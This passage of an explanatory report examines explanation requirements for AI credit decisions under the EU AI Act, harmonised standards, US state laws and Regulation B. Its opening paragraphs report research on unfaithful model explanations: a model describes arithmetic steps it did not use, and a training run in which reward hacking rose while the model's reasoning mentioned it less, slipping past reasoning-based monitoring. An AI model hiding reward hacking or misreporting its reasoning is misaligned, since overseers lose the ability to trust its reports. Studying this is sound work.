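The answers may be wrong, however. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study by the AI company Anthropic, examined the internal workings of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one part estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Like explanation B, this account was clear and plausible, but it did not describe what the model had done.

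A training run at Google shows how an explanation's accuracy can deteriorate. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for reward hacking accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% during training, while hacking-related words in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

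If those signs track the number of hacks, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 by the end, while the number that the model mentioned fell from about 89 to 80. Someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run without the penalty on the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, use the episode to explain why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. A single small run cannot show how often chatbots in use leave out their real reasons, and the reasoning a model writes while it works may differ from the answer it gives when asked why afterwards.

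Newer models can also do more without writing out their reasoning. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

The IEEE's present-or-absent test works poorly for such systems. A chatbot that answers "why" questions has a "why" function, even if its answers are false. The draft's definition of transparency requires honesty, so an assessor could reject false answers, but would first need a way to detect them. Accident investigators would have a similar problem at level 4, where the log has to include the reasons for decisions. If that log consisted of the model's written reasoning, by the end of Google's run it would have omitted more than a third of the hacks. A level 2 log,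 which records only inputs and outputs, would not have this weakness.

The removal test works better because it checks the explanation against the system's behaviour. Suppose the bank lets a chatbot discuss refusals but leaves the decisions to the formula. If the chatbot tells the applicant they were refused because their job was new, the bank's staff can change the length of employment and see that the score is still 0. If a language model makes the decisions, the staff would have to run each version of the application many times, since the model's answer can vary for the same input.

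Researchers are also trying to check a model's reasons by looking inside it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a way to turn a model's activations (the lists of numbers it computes between input and output) into readable text. That text is also a post hoc explanation, so it needs to be tested for accuracy. Lindsey writes that such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

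## How the documents enter law

In the European Union, a standard gains legal force when the European Commission requests it, approves it and cites it in the EU's Official Journal. In the United States, some state laws give companies a legal advantage if they follow NIST's AI RMF. Other laws require lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, whatever standards they follow.

### What the EU AI Act requires

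The AI Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness among its high-risk uses. It calls the company that develops such a system the *provider* and the organisation that uses it the *deployer*. If the bank bought its model, the supplier is the provider and the bank is the deployer. Three articles deal with explanation:

- **Article 13** requires providers to design a high-risk system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output.
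- **Article 14** requires providers to make human oversight possible. The people in charge must be able to interpret the output correctly, and to disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily.
- **Article 86** lets a person ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

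The Act does not cover systems that only follow rules people wrote, so it may not apply to a formula whose weights the bank's staff chose by hand. It is more likely to apply if the supplier derived the weights from data on past borrowers.

Articles 13 and 14 mainly help the bank's staff, who could use letter C (the bare formula) if the supplier told them what the inputs meant. Article 86 helps the applicant. Letter A ("Your debt was too high") gives a main element of the decision but omits the model's role. Letter B cites the new job, which played no part in the decision.

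Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and for credit decisions EU law often does. The EU's data protection regulation entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check, the EU Court of Justice held that this information must explain the procedure and principles actually applied. A complex formula is not enough, but it may be enough to say how different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could therefore tell the applicant that a debt of 0.25 instead of 0.5 would have led to approval. B would fail this test, and C probably would too, because the applicant cannot understand it.

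### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply to lenders from 2 August 2026. In May 2026 the EU adopted an amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed them, partly because the standards were not ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, the rules for credit and the other uses in the Act's Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

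The start date for Article 86 is less clear. The article is in a different chapter from Articles 13 and 14, and most of the Act has applied since August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for those systems do not start until December 2027.

Banks welcomed the delay, according to *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026), although they still had to start telling customers about their chatbots in August 2026. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendment only postponed them.

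### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

A standard has to go through several steps before it can help a provider show that it meets these requirements:

1. **Legal requirement.** Since 1985, EU product laws of this kind have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to European standards.
2. **Request.** The Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards, and they can refuse. It made its first request for the AI Act in May 2023 and replaced it in June 2025.
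3. **Drafting.** Experts appointed through national standards bodies write the text in the joint committee JTC 21. Commission officials attend as observers and advise on the law. A public enquiry follows, and then normally a formal vote.
4. **Assessment.** The Commission compares the finished standard with the Act and with its request. Its checklist asks, for example, whether the wording leaves room for arbitrary choices and whether other people could reproduce the tests.
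5. **Citation.** If the Commission is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the Official Journal. An annex to the standard shows which clauses correspond to which legal requirements.
6. **Presumption of conformity.** Under Article 40, authorities must presume that a system that meets the cited standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. An authority that disagrees has to prove its case.

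Providers can show compliance without following the standard, but they then lose the presumption of conformity. The European Parliament or a member state can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the citation.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including transparency and human oversight, and calls for standards that cover every element of Articles 13 and 14. The request does not cover Article 86, so even if a supplier followed every resulting standard, the bank would still have to work out for itself what to tell a refused applicant.

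An ISO/IEC or IEEE document gives no presumption of conformity by itself. CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international text, but it still gives no presumption until the Commission assesses and cites it. For example, CEN and CENELEC have already adopted the ISO/IEC taxonomy of transparency information (iTeh Standards, *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025*, 2025), but it would still need that assessment and citation.

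In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, the European Commission said that ISO/IEC 42001, the standard on AI management systems, could not be used for the quality management that Article 17 of the AI Act requires. The standard and the Act define "risk" differently, and their management systems have different aims.

JTC 21 therefore wrote its own quality management standard, EN 18286. Portail Qualité listed it as published in July 2026, but the European Parliament gives the date as October. The Parliament's note does not mention a citation in the Official Journal, and without one EN 18286 gives no presumption of conformity.

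### The transparency standard

The standard closest to Article 13 is prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It was in development in July 2026. In October, the European Parliament still described every requested standard except EN 18286 as under development.

The part numbers of EN 18229 can mislead anyone who looks them up, because JTC 21 has changed what the parts cover. It first planned to cover transparency, logging and human oversight together in Part 1, according to *prSRPS EN 18229:2025* (2025), a catalogue entry from ISS, Serbia's standards institute. In 2025, Part 2 was to cover accuracy and robustness. In March 2026, JTC 21 planned to put transparency and human oversight together in Part 3. By July, each of the three topics had its own part: logging in Part 1, transparency in Part 2 and human oversight in Part 3.

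No draft of Part 2 appears to be public. According to the abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, Part 2 will provide "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance for transparency of AI systems", mainly for organisations that put these systems on the market. The abstract does not mention explainability, ISO/IEC 12792 or TS 6254.

The Commission's request limits what JTC 21 can borrow. The standards should use international terminology where possible, but their definitions may not contradict the Act's aims. A clause that only refers to another standard cannot claim to cover the legal requirements that standard addresses, so citing TS 6254 alone would not satisfy Article 13.

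The definitions in TS 6254 could also conflict with Article 14, because they arguably allow an explanation to give a justification that the system never used, as letter B does. Staff who relied on letter B would misinterpret the model's output, but the article requires the system to let them interpret it correctly. If JTC 21 adopted the definitions unchanged, the Commission would have good grounds to object.

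The other two parts are further along. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the logging draft went to public enquiry on 28 May 2026, more than fifteen months after its due date. The enquiry on the human oversight draft ran until 7 October.

According to the contents list in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, the human oversight draft has a clause on "Interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools". The clause covers support and training material for "designated persons", the people assigned to oversee the system. Other clauses deal with testing for automation bias and with functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output. At the bank, the designated persons would be loan officers, so this part would not give the applicant an explanation either.

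### State laws that name the AI RMF

Colorado's AI Act, as the legislature passed it in 2024, required companies to use reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by high-risk AI systems, including those used in lending. The AI RMF mattered in two ways:

- **Reasonable care.** A deployer needed a reasonable risk management programme, and the act named the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as yardsticks for it. A deployer that met this and its other duties under the act gained a presumption that it had used reasonable care, which the state's attorney general could rebut.
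- **Defence.** A company that found and corrected its own violation had a defence if it otherwise complied with the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework.

ISO/IEC 42001 could help a company in Colorado, where the law used it as evidence of careful management. The European Commission found it unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because the EU needed a standard that matched the Act's specific duties.

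Colorado's lawmakers later delayed the act's start from February to June 2026 to give themselves time to reconsider it. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. A company should therefore check the text in force before relying on either provision.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It gives a defence to a company that discovers a violation through an internal review while substantially complying with the *Generative Artificial Intelligence Profile*, a companion to the AI RMF, or another recognised framework. The profile covers systems that produce text, images and other content, so it is a poor match for a three-input loan formula. The bank would probably rely on another framework, such as the AI RMF itself.

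The AI RMF recommends that organisations explain, validate and document their models and interpret the output in context. The bank could do all of this in an internal file that no applicant sees, so following the framework would not oblige it to explain any individual refusal.

A separate provision of Colorado's 2024 act required a deployer to tell a person who received an unfavourable decision the principal reasons for it, how far the AI system had contributed, and what data the system had used. The Texas act does not require a private lender to explain a refusal.

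Neither state law names NIST's *Four Principles* or IEEE 7001, nor does the Commission's request. Both state laws accept other recognised risk management frameworks, but *Four Principles* and IEEE 7001 do not fit that description well.

### Reasons for refusing credit

American lenders had to give reasons for refusing credit long before any of these documents existed. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, generally requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If the lender refuses, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant did not reach the qualifying score is not enough.

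The official commentary on Regulation B adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If a scoring system made the decision, the lender can cite only factors the system scored. This requirement is close to NIST's explanation accuracy principle, but it has the force of law.

B therefore fails. "Length of employment" is one of the reasons on the regulation's sample form, and a lender that had scored it could properly give it as a reason, but this bank's model did not score it. C also fails, because it gives no specific reason for refusing this person.

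A looks safe, but it may be incomplete. The commentary describes an acceptable way to choose the principal reasons: compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose that those applicants averaged 0.7 for income, 0.55 for credit history and 0.4 for debt:

| Factor | Average points of those who just passed | This applicant's points | Shortfall |
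|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Credit history | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Debt | −0.24 | −0.30 | 0.06 |

The shortfalls add up to 0.15, the amount by which the applicant missed the threshold. The income shortfall is the largest, so the bank should list income first and debt second. Letter A mentions only debt. The commentary also allows a comparison with the average for all applicants, which could change the order.

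Regulation B does not require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or what change would have led to approval. A lender could accurately give "income" and "debt" as its reasons and still leave the applicant unsure what to do next.

EU lenders face a similar duty under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which applies from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers request a clear explanation of a creditworthiness assessment that involved automated processing of their data. Like Regulation B, the directive does not depend on any of the standards.

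### Should standards bodies fill in the law?

The case for leaving detail to standards is strongest for technical matters. Few legislators could specify a log format or a test for automation bias, and a committee can revise a standard without reopening the law. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission argues that turning legal requirements into specifications takes technical skill and industry experience. The Commission also considers it reasonable for companies to take an active part, because they are the main users of the standards.

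The EU's experience does not support the argument that standards can be written faster than legislation. CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and only one of the requested standards had appeared by October 2026. Parliament and the member states amended the Act itself before the committee finished. The Commission's current request expires on 28 February 2027, so it may need another extension.

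In a September 2025 presentation, *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), the committee's secretariat blames the delays on the difficulty of the subject, the need for consensus and an influx of experts who had never drafted a standard. The following month the two bodies adopted emergency measures. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, a small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. Drafts that passed a public enquiry would skip the formal vote, and any comments would be left for the next version. This saves time, but a flaw that a consumer group spots during the enquiry may remain in the published version.

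The drafters are unelected, and outsiders cannot easily find out who employs them. In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, complained to the European Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the drafting. The group wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, and to make consultants disclose their clients.

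The European Commission replied that civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts in a survey by the committee's own inclusiveness group. But it acknowledged that it has no official statistics and that the list of members does not give their professional affiliations. An "independent" may be a consultant with corporate clients, and the complainant wanted to know about such ties. A head count also cannot show who writes the text. As a partial counterweight, the EU gives the consumer body ANEC about €1.37 million a year for all its standards work, and ANEC has experts in every JTC 21 working group.

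Access to the texts is also a problem, since even the draft on human oversight costs at least €105.20 at DIN. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission*, the EU Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It found that the public interest in disclosing them overrode the standards bodies' commercial interests, so people could request them from the Commission.

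The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. It argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, and that it must refuse access to drafting documents to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter of April 2026, notes that the Court did not decide whether the public interest extends to minutes and lists of participants. The Commission's reading is plausible, but it means people gain a right to see the text only after they can no longer influence it. They can comment earlier, during the public enquiry, if they know about it and can obtain the draft.

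The European Ombudsman closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration, according to the case record, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026). She nevertheless asked the Commission to make the process more transparent, as her office announced two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).
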